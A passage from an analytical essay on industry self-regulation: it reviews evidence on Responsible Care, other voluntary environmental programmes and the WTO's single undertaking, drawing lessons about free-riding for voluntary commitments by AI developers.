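In 1990 members were larger and better known than non-members and concentrated more on chemicals. They also operated in dirtier sectors and polluted more than their size and sector would predict. Most of them were in the association before the programme existed, so they could not have joined to hide behind it, even though the pattern looks like adverse selection. In the later sample used in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger), firms that were already members in 1988 and 1989 owned 89 per cent of the plants in the programme.

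Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide better evidence. They too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, though the difference was smaller and less certain. King and Lenox add that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox first pooled all firms for the years 1990 to 1996 and found that members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The estimate controls for size, sector and how dirty a firm was at the start, but it still compares one set of firms with another, and the two may differ in other ways. If members had older plants that slowed their improvement, for example, the programme would wrongly appear to be the cause.

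The second estimate compares each firm with itself over time, which removes any difference between firms that stays the same from year to year. The effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, but this doesn't show that membership had no effect. The estimate depends on the few firms that joined or left during those years, because firms that were members throughout can't be compared with themselves as non-members. The estimated shortfall for members was larger than in the pooled comparison (0.070 against 0.045 on the study's scale), but its standard error was almost three times as large.

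A third comparison added the years 1987 to 1989, so that long-standing members also had a "before" period. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows the percentage-point increase in the yearly rate of emissions reduction from 1990 onwards.

| Estimate | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| By firm, pooled | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| By firm, fixed differences removed | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| By facility, pooled | 13.1 | 5.7 |
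| By facility, fixed differences removed | 19.3 | 10.7 |

The gap between members and non-members is statistically significant in all four rows. King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before the programme. That fits the two firm-level rows, but in the facility-level rows members also sped up, though by less than non-members. Firms with many plants count for more in the facility-level rows, so perhaps large members did better than small ones.

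King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and officials turned their attention to firms outside the programme, though they did not measure this pressure. If they are right, Responsible Care may have worked mainly on non-members rather than backfiring. In the terms used above for AI agreements, leakage would then be negative, and a comparison with non-members would understate the programme's benefit. Members may also have made the cheap improvements before 1990 and had only expensive ones left.

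King and Lenox acknowledge other limits to their study. Their models explain very little of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions drop suddenly when a firm installs new equipment and then hardly change for years. They measured only toxic emissions, although the codes also covered accidents and dealings with suppliers. They consider the evidence that members did worse to be weak, but are more confident that membership did not help.

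### Did membership itself increase pollution?

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that the first study could not settle the matter, because it either ignored why firms joined or relied on too few firms that changed their status. They looked for instrumental variables, which are influences on a firm's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local rules forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining would cost the company less because it would have to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joined, its plant in Louisiana would become a member's plant too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed.

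In a draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by about 5 per cent. The margin of error ran from a 2 per cent cut to a 12 per cent increase, so the effect could have been zero. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year at the time, so joining would have cancelled roughly four years of normal progress.

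This goes further than King and Lenox, who found slower improvement among members but could not clearly attribute it to the programme. The size of the effect is doubtful because the estimate changed so much between draft and publication. The method also assumes that what a firm learns at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another. Some of the estimates depend on whether a firm belonged to the association before 1989, and firms that did may have differed from the rest in ways that still affected their pollution years later.

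A plant might become dirtier after its firm joins Responsible Care because the firm treats membership as a substitute for cutting pollution, or because regulators inspect members less. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention both possibilities but did not test them. In their draft, the dirtiest plants did somewhat better under the programme than the cleaner ones, which might mean that advice from other members helped the firms with the most to learn.

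### Fewer serious accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69 per cent.

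That figure should be treated with caution because it implies that, without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the non-members' rate of 1.12. Members' actual rate was 1.59, also higher than non-members'. Members may have run far more dangerous plants, but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which the study estimates would still save around $180 million a year.

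Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to differences in the costs and benefits to firms. More attention from senior managers can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Cutting toxic emissions often takes expensive new equipment, and for chemicals that the law did not restrict, it might earn the firm nothing.

If they are right, members had adopted every code but still practised selective adoption, working on the code that resembles provision B and neglecting the one that resembles provision A. But the five developers would do B even without an agreement, whereas Responsible Care seems to have led firms to do something profitable that they had been neglecting, possibly because chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and answer to their peers.

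### Compulsory certification from 2005

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how the association tightened the programme. In 1996 it added a voluntary review by other members. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, compared with 13 per cent in 1988, so members had to do little beyond what the law already required. Lenox was still sceptical that year because joining cost little and nobody enforced the rules, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

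*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the final version of the study, covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change in non-members' emissions over the same years. On average, certification had no detectable effect. In the 2013 draft, emissions were falling in both groups, and members' emissions did not begin to fall faster.

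One reason may be that the auditors checked whether a firm had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the programme did not require the firm to reach any particular level of emissions. An auditor under the White House Accord would be in a similar position when checking that a company's controls work as the company intended. The draft may also have blurred the result by counting every member as certified from 2005, although some may not have finished their audits until 2007.

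Certification doesn't seem to have reduced accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect. This is compatible with the earlier finding on accidents, because they tested the effect of adding certification to the programme, not the effect of the programme itself.

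### The association's own figures

According to the American Chemistry Council's own report, *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), its members have cut their hazardous air pollutant emissions by 6 per cent since 2017. They have also reduced the intensity of their emissions of sulphur oxides by 39 per cent, nitrogen oxides by 15 per cent and greenhouse gases by 14 per cent. Nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits.

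Intensity normally means emissions per unit of output, so a firm that grows can lower its intensity while emitting more in total. The association also gives no comparable figures for non-members. In 1996 it could have published an even more impressive figure, because the whole industry had cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in a decade, even though firms outside the programme had sped up their cuts more than members had.

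## What other voluntary programmes show about free-riding

Responsible Care is one programme in one industry, so its poor record on pollution may be partly due to the chemical industry. Other voluntary programmes differ in who has to join, whether an outsider checks what members do, and whether the organisers expel members that do nothing. Economists and political scientists have studied several of these programmes and found mixed results.

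### Entry rules and expulsion

In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash counted only about seven environmental codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. Most were in industries such as chemicals, oil and paper, where firms sell mainly to other manufacturers and share a reputation with their rivals.

The textile association's code was different because members could ignore it, and about two thirds did. Those that adopted it tended to supply brands such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. The adopters hoped to strengthen their ties with these customers, so the code offered them a private benefit, much as provision B does for the five developers.

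The chemical association made its code compulsory for members but says it has never expelled one. In 1996 it began giving a board committee the names of members that were falling behind, and some firms reportedly resigned under the resulting pressure. A quiet resignation removes a poor performer, as expulsion would, but customers and the remaining members get no warning.

Expelling rule-breakers may affect which firms join a programme. In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using a sample of over 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox, dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, unlike the less successful ones.

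Lenox and Nash only speculate that expulsion explains the difference, and four programmes are too few to test the idea. Entry rules could also explain why some programmes have cleaner members. If an association imposes a code on all its existing members, dirty firms have to join, but if the code is optional, they can stay out.

Expulsion can rid a programme of what Lenox calls laggards, members that do not make the effort, but he acknowledges that it does nothing about free-riders outside the programme. An expelled laggard becomes one of those free-riders. Competition law prevents the remaining members from boycotting it or raising its costs, so they can punish it only by denying it the benefits of membership.

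### What a green club sells

Those benefits are the subject of club theory. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat a voluntary environmental programme as a club and its good reputation as a club good. A factory could install the same filters as members without joining, but it would not share the club's reputation.

Members of a voluntary programme earn the use of its name by doing the work it requires. Prakash and Potoski (2009), in *ISO 14001 and firms' environmental and regulatory performance*, therefore call a programme effective only if its members do more than they would have done on their own. If members can use the name without doing the work, customers and regulators eventually learn that it means little, and careful members lose the benefit of their work.

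The five-developer example shows how this can happen. Suppose customers can judge the club as a whole but not its individual members. Each member gains 3 in reputation if all five carry out provision A, and this gain falls in proportion to the share that skip it. The table leaves out provision B and assumes that the other four firms carry out A.

| Rule | Payoff to a firm that does A | Payoff to a firm that skips A |
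|---|---|---|
| No expulsion, reputation gain of up to 3 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Expulsion for skipping A, gain of up to 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Expulsion for skipping A, gain of up to 1.5 | 3 | 4 |

Without expulsion, a firm that skips A reduces the whole club's reputation by a fifth but bears only its own share of that loss. The firm gains overall, so all five firms skip A, the club's name becomes worthless and each firm ends up with nothing. Expulsion prevents this if the name is worth 3. If it is worth only 1.5, as in the original example, a firm would rather be outside the club than do the work. Expulsion therefore works only if membership is valuable enough and somebody can find out which firm skipped A.

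### Why members and outsiders are hard to compare

It is hard to measure whether voluntary programmes change what their members do, because firms choose whether to join, and those that do may already have been different from the rest. This problem is called self-selection. Suppose a programme has no effect, and firms with ambitious managers cut their emissions by 6 per cent a year while the rest cut theirs by 2 per cent. If only the ambitious firms join, members will do better by 4 percentage points and the programme will seem to work. If the firms that join are instead those with old plants and angry neighbours, and they cut emissions more slowly than the rest, the same programme will seem to do harm.

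*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) reviews evidence that voluntary schemes attract both firms that have already cut pollution and firms with poor environmental records. Arora and Cason (1996) and Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the 33/50 programme, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. Firms that had already made larger cuts were more likely to join, mainly to publicise those cuts. The agency launched the programme in 1991 but measured progress from 1988, so its totals included three years of cuts that the programme could not have caused. Other studies in the review found that firms with poor environmental records were more likely to join voluntary schemes because they were under more pressure.

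Matching is the simplest remedy. Researchers pair each member with an outsider of similar size, sector and past emissions, and compare the two. This accounts for differences that appear in the data, but not for unrecorded ones such as how much a chief executive cares about pollution.

Fixed effects control for lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. The method fails if something else changes at the same time, for example if a new chief executive signs the firm up and replaces its old boilers in the same year.

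Researchers can also use instrumental variables, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did, to isolate the variation in membership that comes from outside influences. Good instruments are rare, and nobody can fully prove that an instrument affects pollution only through membership.

### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

The Climate Challenge, an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry, is a good test of what firms do when nobody can punish them. The industry wanted to show that voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases would make regulation unnecessary. Each utility chose its own commitment for 2000 and reported its progress annually. The department reviewed the reports but set no emissions limits and imposed no penalties, and utilities could leave at any time.

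Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Sixty-two of them signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after helping to write the rules during more than a year of negotiations. Another 21 signed later, and 49 never did.

Early joiners were more prominent in their states and more likely to belong to the main trade association. They faced more environmentally minded politicians and had already invested more in controlling air pollution. Late joiners had invested even less than the utilities that stayed out, which looks like adverse selection. By then, staying out had become awkward. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit group listed Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

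To allow for self-selection, Delmas and Montes-Sancho first used characteristics like these to estimate how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out. They then used these probabilities, instead of actual membership, to explain how much carbon dioxide each utility emitted per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

| Group, compared with utilities that stayed out | Difference in CO₂ (tons per megawatt-hour) | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
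|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | −0.06 | 0.15 | No |
| Early joiners | −0.49 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Late joiners | +0.19 | 0.22 | No |

Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners made real cuts and late joiners cooperated only symbolically, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. They calculate that joining early would take an average utility from 0.69 tons to 0.204, a fall of 70 per cent, yet they describe it as a relative decrease of 14.1 per cent.

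More seriously, the estimates explain the level of a utility's emissions rather than the change since it joined, so they can't rule out that early joiners were cleaner from the start. The method also assumes that factors such as political pressure affect emissions only through the programme, but a utility in a state with strict environmental politicians might well burn less coal even without joining. An earlier evaluation of 50 utilities over the programme's first two years also found no significant difference, which gives some independent support to the result for all participants.

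Early joiners put up with members that did nothing. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that they did so because they had the most to lose from regulation and feared that the agreement would collapse if they left. A long list of members was useful to them even if some were idle.

Early and late members also seem to differ in Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large companies to deal with climate change. *Can investor coalitions regulate corporate climate action* (Hastreiter, 2024) cites a study by Zink in which early members supported more climate-related shareholder proposals than late joiners or non-members. But Zink found no sign that members had moved their own money out of high-carbon companies, although an earlier study had. If Zink is right, members voted for climate action but did not make investment changes that could affect their returns. Hastreiter warns that none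 of these studies establishes cause. The same warning applies to the White House AI commitments, whose early signatories scored higher but were mostly the largest developers.

### Ski resorts with no standards to meet

The US ski industry's Sustainable Slopes programme, founded in 2000, was looser still, with no specific environmental standards, outside oversight or penalties for poor performance. In *Is Greener Whiter?*, Rivera and De Leon (2004) found that member ski areas in the western United States tended to have lower environmental ratings than non-members. They also found that resorts were more likely to take part if they faced pressure from federal and state agencies, local environmental groups and public opinion. The Los Angeles Times article *Ski resorts not so green* quoted them describing "free-riding behavior" by resorts that wanted a greener reputation without doing the work.

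The ratings covered 2001 and 2002, when the programme was barely two years old and had had very little time to change how resorts used water or cleared forest. The finding is therefore better evidence about which resorts joined than about how membership affected them. It fits adverse selection well, because a resort under attack from campaigners benefits more from a green label than one that nobody complains about.

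According to SAM Magazine's *Academics areas differ on sustainable slopes* (2004), resorts disputed the ratings, which came from yearly report cards issued by an environmental group, the Ski Area Citizens Coalition. The resorts complained that the ratings left out many of the steps they take, and the researchers replied that no other third-party data existed. If the coalition marked resorts down mainly for expanding, for instance, a resort could have saved a lot of energy and still got a poor grade.

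More than 200 ski areas have signed on to the programme, according to the National Ski Areas Association's *Sustainable Slopes* page. The association offers them artwork, badges and the chance to apply for grants. Club theory suggests that a programme with such weak rules should instead lose its reputation and then its members. The programme may have improved since 2004. It is also possible that few skiers look into what the badge means, in which case weak rules do a programme little harm.

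### Outside auditors and ISO 14001

The most encouraging results come from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard and the world's most widely adopted voluntary environmental programme. To be certified, a site must set up a system for managing its environmental effects and have outside auditors check it. The standard does not set emission limits.

Potoski and Prakash (2005) titled their paper *Covenants with weak swords* because they consider the standard's monitoring and penalties weak. Certification still seemed to help. Among more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, the certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. In another study, of about 3,700 US facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that certified sites also complied better with government regulations.

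Prakash and Potoski's *The Voluntary Environmentalists* uses treatment-effects models to deal with self-selection. These models jointly estimate a site's decision to join and its later performance, so that hidden traits that influence both are not counted as an effect of the programme. Like the two-stage method used for the Climate Challenge, the models are only as good as their assumptions about why firms join.

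*ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, a narrower study by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, found a more limited effect at American factories that make transport equipment. It used an instrumental variable and estimated the effect separately for sites with high and low releases. Certification reduced on-site toxic releases only among the top 10 per cent of polluters, and it did not reduce the toxic waste that factories sent elsewhere.

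Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 works because better management pays for itself and removes the root causes of legal violations. A factory that services its filters on schedule avoids both breakdowns and fines. If they are right, the standard works mainly for requirements like provision B, as Responsible Care did for accidents. The results are therefore weak evidence that an audit can make a firm do costly work that benefits only others.

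The political scientists Potoski and Prakash acknowledged in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (2013) that, even after years of study, researchers still disagreed about whether voluntary programmes reduce members' pollution. Counting successes would not settle the question, because a programme can succeed on one outcome and fail on another.

| Programme | Entry | Checking | Expulsion or penalties | Measured effect |
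|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Compulsory for members of the association | Mostly self-assessment at first; compulsory outside audits from 2005 | No expulsions in the first decade | No faster cuts in toxic emissions, perhaps slower; fewer serious accidents; no detectable effect of the audits |
| Climate Challenge | Open to utilities, which set their own targets | Government review of members' own reports | None | No significant difference overall; lower emissions among early joiners |
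| Sustainable Slopes | Open to ski areas | None | None | Members had lower ratings than non-members |
| ISO 14001 | Open to sites that pass an audit | Outside auditors | Weak | Larger cuts in pollution and better legal compliance; in one industry, cuts only at the most polluting sites |

Outside checking looks promising in the studies of ISO 14001 and useless in those of Responsible Care, possibly because the studies measured different things. The ISO 14001 studies compare certified sites with uncertified ones, while the Responsible Care studies measure what audits added to a programme that was already 16 years old. The evidence on expulsion is thinner, because Lenox and Nash compared who joined, not how much members improved afterwards.

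### Why AI programmes are harder to evaluate

Researchers could study factories and power stations because the law made them disclose their emissions. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel used the Toxics Release Inventory, the register behind the Responsible Care studies, to follow how thousands of organisations responded to this requirement. The register lets researchers compare members and non-members on the same measure, and it includes data from before many members joined.

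AI has no such register. No regulator publishes a yearly figure for how dangerous each developer's models are, and it isn't obvious what unit it would use. A pound of arsenic is the same at every factory, but two companies can test for the same dangerous ability in different ways and get results that nobody can compare. Researchers must rely mostly on what developers choose to publish.

This makes AI companies more like the ski resorts than the utilities. The Future of Life Institute's grades and the ski coalition's report cards both come from outside groups that chose their own criteria. Mistral objected to its low grade much as the resorts objected to theirs. Such grades are better than nothing, but a company can always reply that they measure the wrong things.

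There are also too few AI developers for most of these methods. Delmas and Montes-Sancho compared 83 utilities in the programme with 49 outside it. Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, including nearly every large American developer, so a researcher would struggle to find similar companies that had not signed. Comparing each company's conduct before and after signing would avoid this problem, but it would require a record of the earlier conduct. AI companies also release new models so often that their conduct might have changed even if they had not signed.

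It is also hard to tell whether an agreement is reducing the worst risks from AI, because they may be severe but unlikely. A factory emits something every day, so a few years of data will show whether it is improving. But suppose careless AI development carries a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year, and an agreement halves it. The chance of avoiding a disaster for five years would be about 95 per cent with the agreement and 90 per cent without it, so five years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of whether signatories had kept their promises.

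## All-or-nothing membership in trade agreements

Responsible Care made its members accept every code, but each firm decided how much work a code required. Governments have tried a stricter all-or-nothing rule in trade. Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have had to accept nearly all of its agreements, and they can retaliate against the exports of a member that breaks one. Negotiators adopted this rule after an earlier system let countries choose which agreements to accept, much as AI developers can now.

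### The Tokyo codes

Before the WTO, the main trade treaty was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began with 23 members in 1947. Its members met in long negotiating rounds to cut tariffs, the taxes that countries charge on imports. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a country that lowered a tariff for one member had to lower it for all.

By the Tokyo Round of 1973–79, GATT had 102 members. Tariffs had fallen so far that other barriers, such as subsidies and awkward customs procedures, mattered more, but the members could not agree unanimously on rules for these. Instead, they wrote six codes that each country could join or ignore, according to the WTO's *Advancing the Multilateral Trading System* (2015). The codes covered subsidies, customs valuation, import licensing, technical standards, government procurement and anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on goods that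 foreign firms sell unfairly cheaply). Some countries, mainly developed ones, joined every code. Others joined one or two, and many joined none, according to Patel's *Single Undertaking* (2003), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries.

The most-favoured-nation rule applied in principle to most of the codes, so non-signers could get some of the benefits. If a country signed the customs valuation code and stopped taxing imported shoes based on an inflated official price, shoe exporters in every GATT member would gain, including those whose own governments still used inflated prices.

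The government procurement code was different because GATT's rules on equal treatment did not cover what governments buy for themselves. Its signatories could therefore open their tenders to one another's firms while excluding firms from other countries.

Patel thinks rich countries exaggerated the free-riding. He cites a study of American tariff cuts in two earlier rounds, which found that as much as 90 per cent of the affected imports came from countries that had made concessions in return. Negotiators did this by cutting tariffs mostly on goods that their bargaining partners sold. The study is good evidence about tariffs but weaker on the codes, because a country can choose which products get a lower tariff far more easily than it can run a separate customs procedure for each trading partner.

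Many countries also had reasons other than free-riding to stay out. The largest traders had negotiated the codes among themselves and offered them to the rest on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The subsidies code hardly limited farm subsidies, the ones many poorer exporters most wanted to stop.

### From negotiating everything to accepting everything

Ministers launched the next round at Punta del Este, Uruguay, in September 1986 and declared that its launch, conduct and implementation "shall be treated as parts of a single undertaking". WTO staff later paraphrased this as "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

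All-or-nothing membership began as a rule about how to negotiate. Countries could settle every subject at the same time and still let each government choose which of the resulting agreements to sign. India's ambassador held roughly this view in 1987. He thought the talks on goods and on services would start and finish together, but that nobody had promised that every result would bind every country.

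Supporters of the idea had very different aims. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, wanted to be able to hold up the whole package if it disliked the part on agriculture. Latin American farm exporters wanted to stop negotiators from dropping agriculture, as they had in earlier rounds. In Brussels in 1990, these exporters used the rule to reject a compromise among industrial countries that offered them too little.

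The meaning changed in December 1991, when GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, presented a draft that required each country to accept the text on every subject. Patel objects most to the procedure for changing this draft. A country could normally block a text by objecting to it, but this one stood unless every country agreed to amend it. Patel writes that the only changes made were those the major industrial countries had agreed on, and that these countries pressured the rest to accept them.

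People disagree about who turned a negotiating rule into a membership rule. *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* (Wolfe, 2008) reports one account in which American negotiators adopted the idea in 1990 to avoid the fragmentation and free-riding that had followed the Tokyo Round. In another, the idea became prominent in 1991 because negotiators were planning one system for settling all trade disputes and thought the agreements should fit together too.

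The round ended at Marrakesh in April 1994. Its Final Act made the agreement that founded the WTO "open for acceptance as a whole". Under Article XIV of that agreement, a country that ratifies it also accepts the 17 trade agreements in its annexes. Wolfe adds that members cannot make reservations, which are statements that exempt a country from part of a treaty. Goldstein and Sykes (2025) note in *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity* that five of the Tokyo codes, in revised form, now bound every member. New agreements on services and on intellectual property, such as patents and copyright, also bound every member.

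### Why staying out became costly

Countries could ignore the Tokyo codes and remain in GATT. The United States and the European Community, the two largest markets, prevented them from doing the same with the new package by leaving the old GATT and joining the WTO, which kept GATT's provisions for its own members. Goldstein and Sykes explain that other countries had to follow or lose the benefits of GATT membership.

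All-or-nothing membership worked in trade agreements because a country can deny others access to its market or charge higher tariffs on their goods. Cleaner air is different because a country can't keep its neighbours from breathing it.

The costs in the five-developer example can show the effect on a small country. Suppose access to the large markets is worth 4 to the country, and accepting the new rules costs it 3.5 and brings it a benefit of 1. The table leaves out what the country gains when others follow the rules, which it is assumed to get either way.

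| Situation | Payoff if it stays out | Payoff if it accepts the package |
|---|---|---|
| The old treaty still guarantees access | 4 | 1.5 |
| The large markets have left the old treaty | 0 | 1.5 |

The country stays out at first and joins once the large markets have left. It then has 2.5 less than it started with. Its signature therefore shows that it preferred the package to exclusion, but not that the package made it better off. The country could come out ahead if the package also contained something it wanted, such as access to foreign markets for its textiles. If that access was worth 3, the country would end up with 4.5.

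The threat to withhold access continues after a country joins. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once in almost half a century. The WTO's founders removed the loser's power to block rulings or sanctions. They also allowed retaliation across sectors, so a country that failed to protect patents could face higher tariffs on the shirts it exported. These changes made it much harder for countries to join and then carry out only the easiest provisions than it was for chemical firms in Responsible Care.

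### Exceptions to the rule

The WTO has never been entirely all-or-nothing. Two of the Tokyo agreements, on government procurement and civil aircraft, remained plurilateral, meaning they bind only the members that choose to sign. Procurement was easier to leave optional because signatories could shut out non-signers.

Developing countries had to accept the same agreements as everyone else but got longer to comply with many of them. Members also negotiated their own tariff levels and chose which service industries to open to foreign firms. Wolfe concludes that actual obligations differ considerably between members and national implementation is very uneven.

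The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 relied on a critical mass instead of universal membership. Fourteen WTO members, counting the European Community as one, declared that they would abolish tariffs on products such as computers by 2000. Under a form of minimum-participation clause, the agreement would take effect only once participants accounted for about 90 per cent of world trade in these products. Non-participants also got the lower tariffs, under the most-favoured-nation rule, but they sold only about a tenth of the goods, so participants could tolerate their free-riding. Some non-participants, including India, Thailand and Costa Rica, later joined anyway.

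Negotiators had used the same approach in the Uruguay Round. Groups of countries abolished tariffs in an industry when together they accounted for more than 70 per cent of world trade in it. A critical mass is most useful when a few countries do most of the trade. It would be much less useful for a rule on farm subsidies if a large subsidiser stayed out.

Wolfe doubts that such deals can replace big package negotiations. He sees the 1990s agreements on telecommunications, financial services and information technology as unfinished business from the Uruguay Round, and no similar deal had followed by 2008.

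### Common rules or imposed terms?

In 1998, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called the single undertaking "a considerable achievement". Patel quotes him as welcoming common rules for all members, with exceptions for developing countries largely reduced to longer transition periods. Bhagwati thought that few people still believed poorer countries should have special treatment, as many had from the 1950s to the 1970s.

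Julio Lacarte Muro, a Uruguayan ambassador who chaired one of the negotiating groups, defended packages for a different reason, arguing that a developing country could accept a loss on one subject because it would gain on another. Small countries have little to offer in a negotiation about a single product, but they may be able to trade a concession on services for one on agriculture.

The economist Gerald Helleiner wanted to abandon the single undertaking. He argued in 2000 that WTO members are so different that they would reach agreements more easily if they could join some and opt out of others. Patel's objection is more about the power of large countries, which set most of the agenda, have enough staff to follow every subject and can threaten retaliation that a small country cannot match. Linking subjects lets them use their strength in one area to win concessions in another. Patel writes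 that developing countries had become little more than "interested spectators" by the last two years of the Uruguay Round.

Much of this dispute is about whether poorer countries received the gains that were supposed to balance their concessions. Patel says that rich countries mostly kept their barriers to agricultural products and textiles, although the round had brought both under the rules. Wolfe, who defends the single undertaking, accepts that many people saw the result as a lopsided bargain. Developing countries' complaints about implementing the bargain then delayed the start of the next round. A longer transition period does not resolve the problem, because it postpones the burden of a rule that may never suit the country.

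However, the same rule had helped the Latin American exporters in 1990. It gives a weak country some power as long as that country can bear the consequences of refusing the package. The withdrawal from GATT made those consequences too severe.

### Did the rule stall the Doha Round?

Members launched another round at Doha, Qatar, in 2001 and again made it a single undertaking, this time explicitly including the "entry into force" of the results. They set a deadline of 1 January 2005, but *A World Trading System for the Twenty-First Century* (Staiger, 2021) describes the round as suspended.

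Critics object to the rule because it lets a dispute about one subject delay all the others. Some governments would not make concessions on services until they saw progress on agriculture, while others insisted on the reverse. Every member also had to agree to the final package, and small delegations struggled to attend negotiations on so many subjects at once.

The earlier rounds do not prove the critics right, as this table of Wolfe's figures shows.

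| Round | Participants | Use of the single undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1964–67 | 62 | None |
| Tokyo, 1973–79 | 102 | Similar wording at the launch, but no effect on the outcome |
| Uruguay, 1986–94 | 123 | Members had to accept the whole package |
| Doha, from 2001 | 151 by 2008 | The same rule for conduct, conclusion and entry into force |

Trade rounds that used the all-or-nothing rule lasted longer, but they also had more participants and harder subjects. Wolfe points out that talks on agriculture and services began in 2000 outside any package and made no progress. A country asked to cut its farm subsidies has little reason to agree if it gets nothing in return.

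The WTO argued in 2015 that the main obstacle was disagreement among the most important members, not the negotiating procedures. Agreement may have become harder because emerging and developing economies' share of world output had grown, by Staiger's figures, from 37 per cent in 1980 to nearly 60 per cent by the time he wrote. The United States and Europe could no longer settle most of a deal between themselves and present it to everyone else.

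Also unlike in 1994, no large trader left to found a new organisation, so a country that refused the Doha package kept all the market access it already had. In the small-country example, this is the first row of the table, where staying out is worth 4 and accepting the package is worth 1.5. An all-or-nothing rule can persuade reluctant countries to join only if they lose something by refusing. Otherwise, it gives each of them a veto over a larger package.

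The round's biggest success came in 2013, when members agreed on a smaller package without waiting to settle the rest. The package included the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures and lets developing countries decide when to carry out its provisions. This suggests that a looser rule helped, although customs paperwork is also less divisive than farm subsidies.

### How the WTO lost support in the United States

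Goldstein and Sykes argue that the WTO's rigidity also lost it the support of its most powerful member. GATT's rules were vaguer, and governments could bend them to satisfy an important industry at home without leaving the system. The WTO's treaty is about seven times as long as GATT's, and until recently a country accused of breaking it could not avoid a ruling.

This became a serious problem after China joined the WTO in 2001. Rising Chinese imports hurt American manufacturing regions, and WTO rules did not deal well with China's state-owned companies. New rules would have needed the consent of China and all its allies. American officials also believed that the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, had invented obligations that the United States never accepted. Successive administrations blocked new appointments to the body until it could no longer function. The United States then imposed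 tariffs that broke WTO rules.

The single undertaking is only part of this explanation, and perhaps not the largest part. The United States had helped to design the 1994 package, so nobody had forced it to accept terms it opposed at the time. It complained mostly about later rulings and about how hard it was to change the rules, which was hard because members decide by consensus. The WTO could have made amendments easier without dropping the single undertaking, or dropped it and kept the same court.

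The case shows a limit to using market access as leverage. The threat of losing the American market persuaded other countries to join the WTO, but it could not make the United States itself obey the rules. Goldstein and Sykes conclude that powerful countries will act alone when this suits them better.

### Agreements among willing members in 2026

Governments tired of waiting for unanimity have tried to write new plurilateral agreements, which would bind only the countries that sign them. Adding one to the WTO's rules still requires a consensus of all members, so reluctant countries can stop others from going ahead within the WTO. The single undertaking had instead forced reluctant countries to accept what others had negotiated.

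The largest example is the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which would make investing abroad simpler. It has 131 participants, or 79 per cent of the WTO's members. They have proposed adding it to the WTO's rules 12 times without success, at least once because of India alone, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

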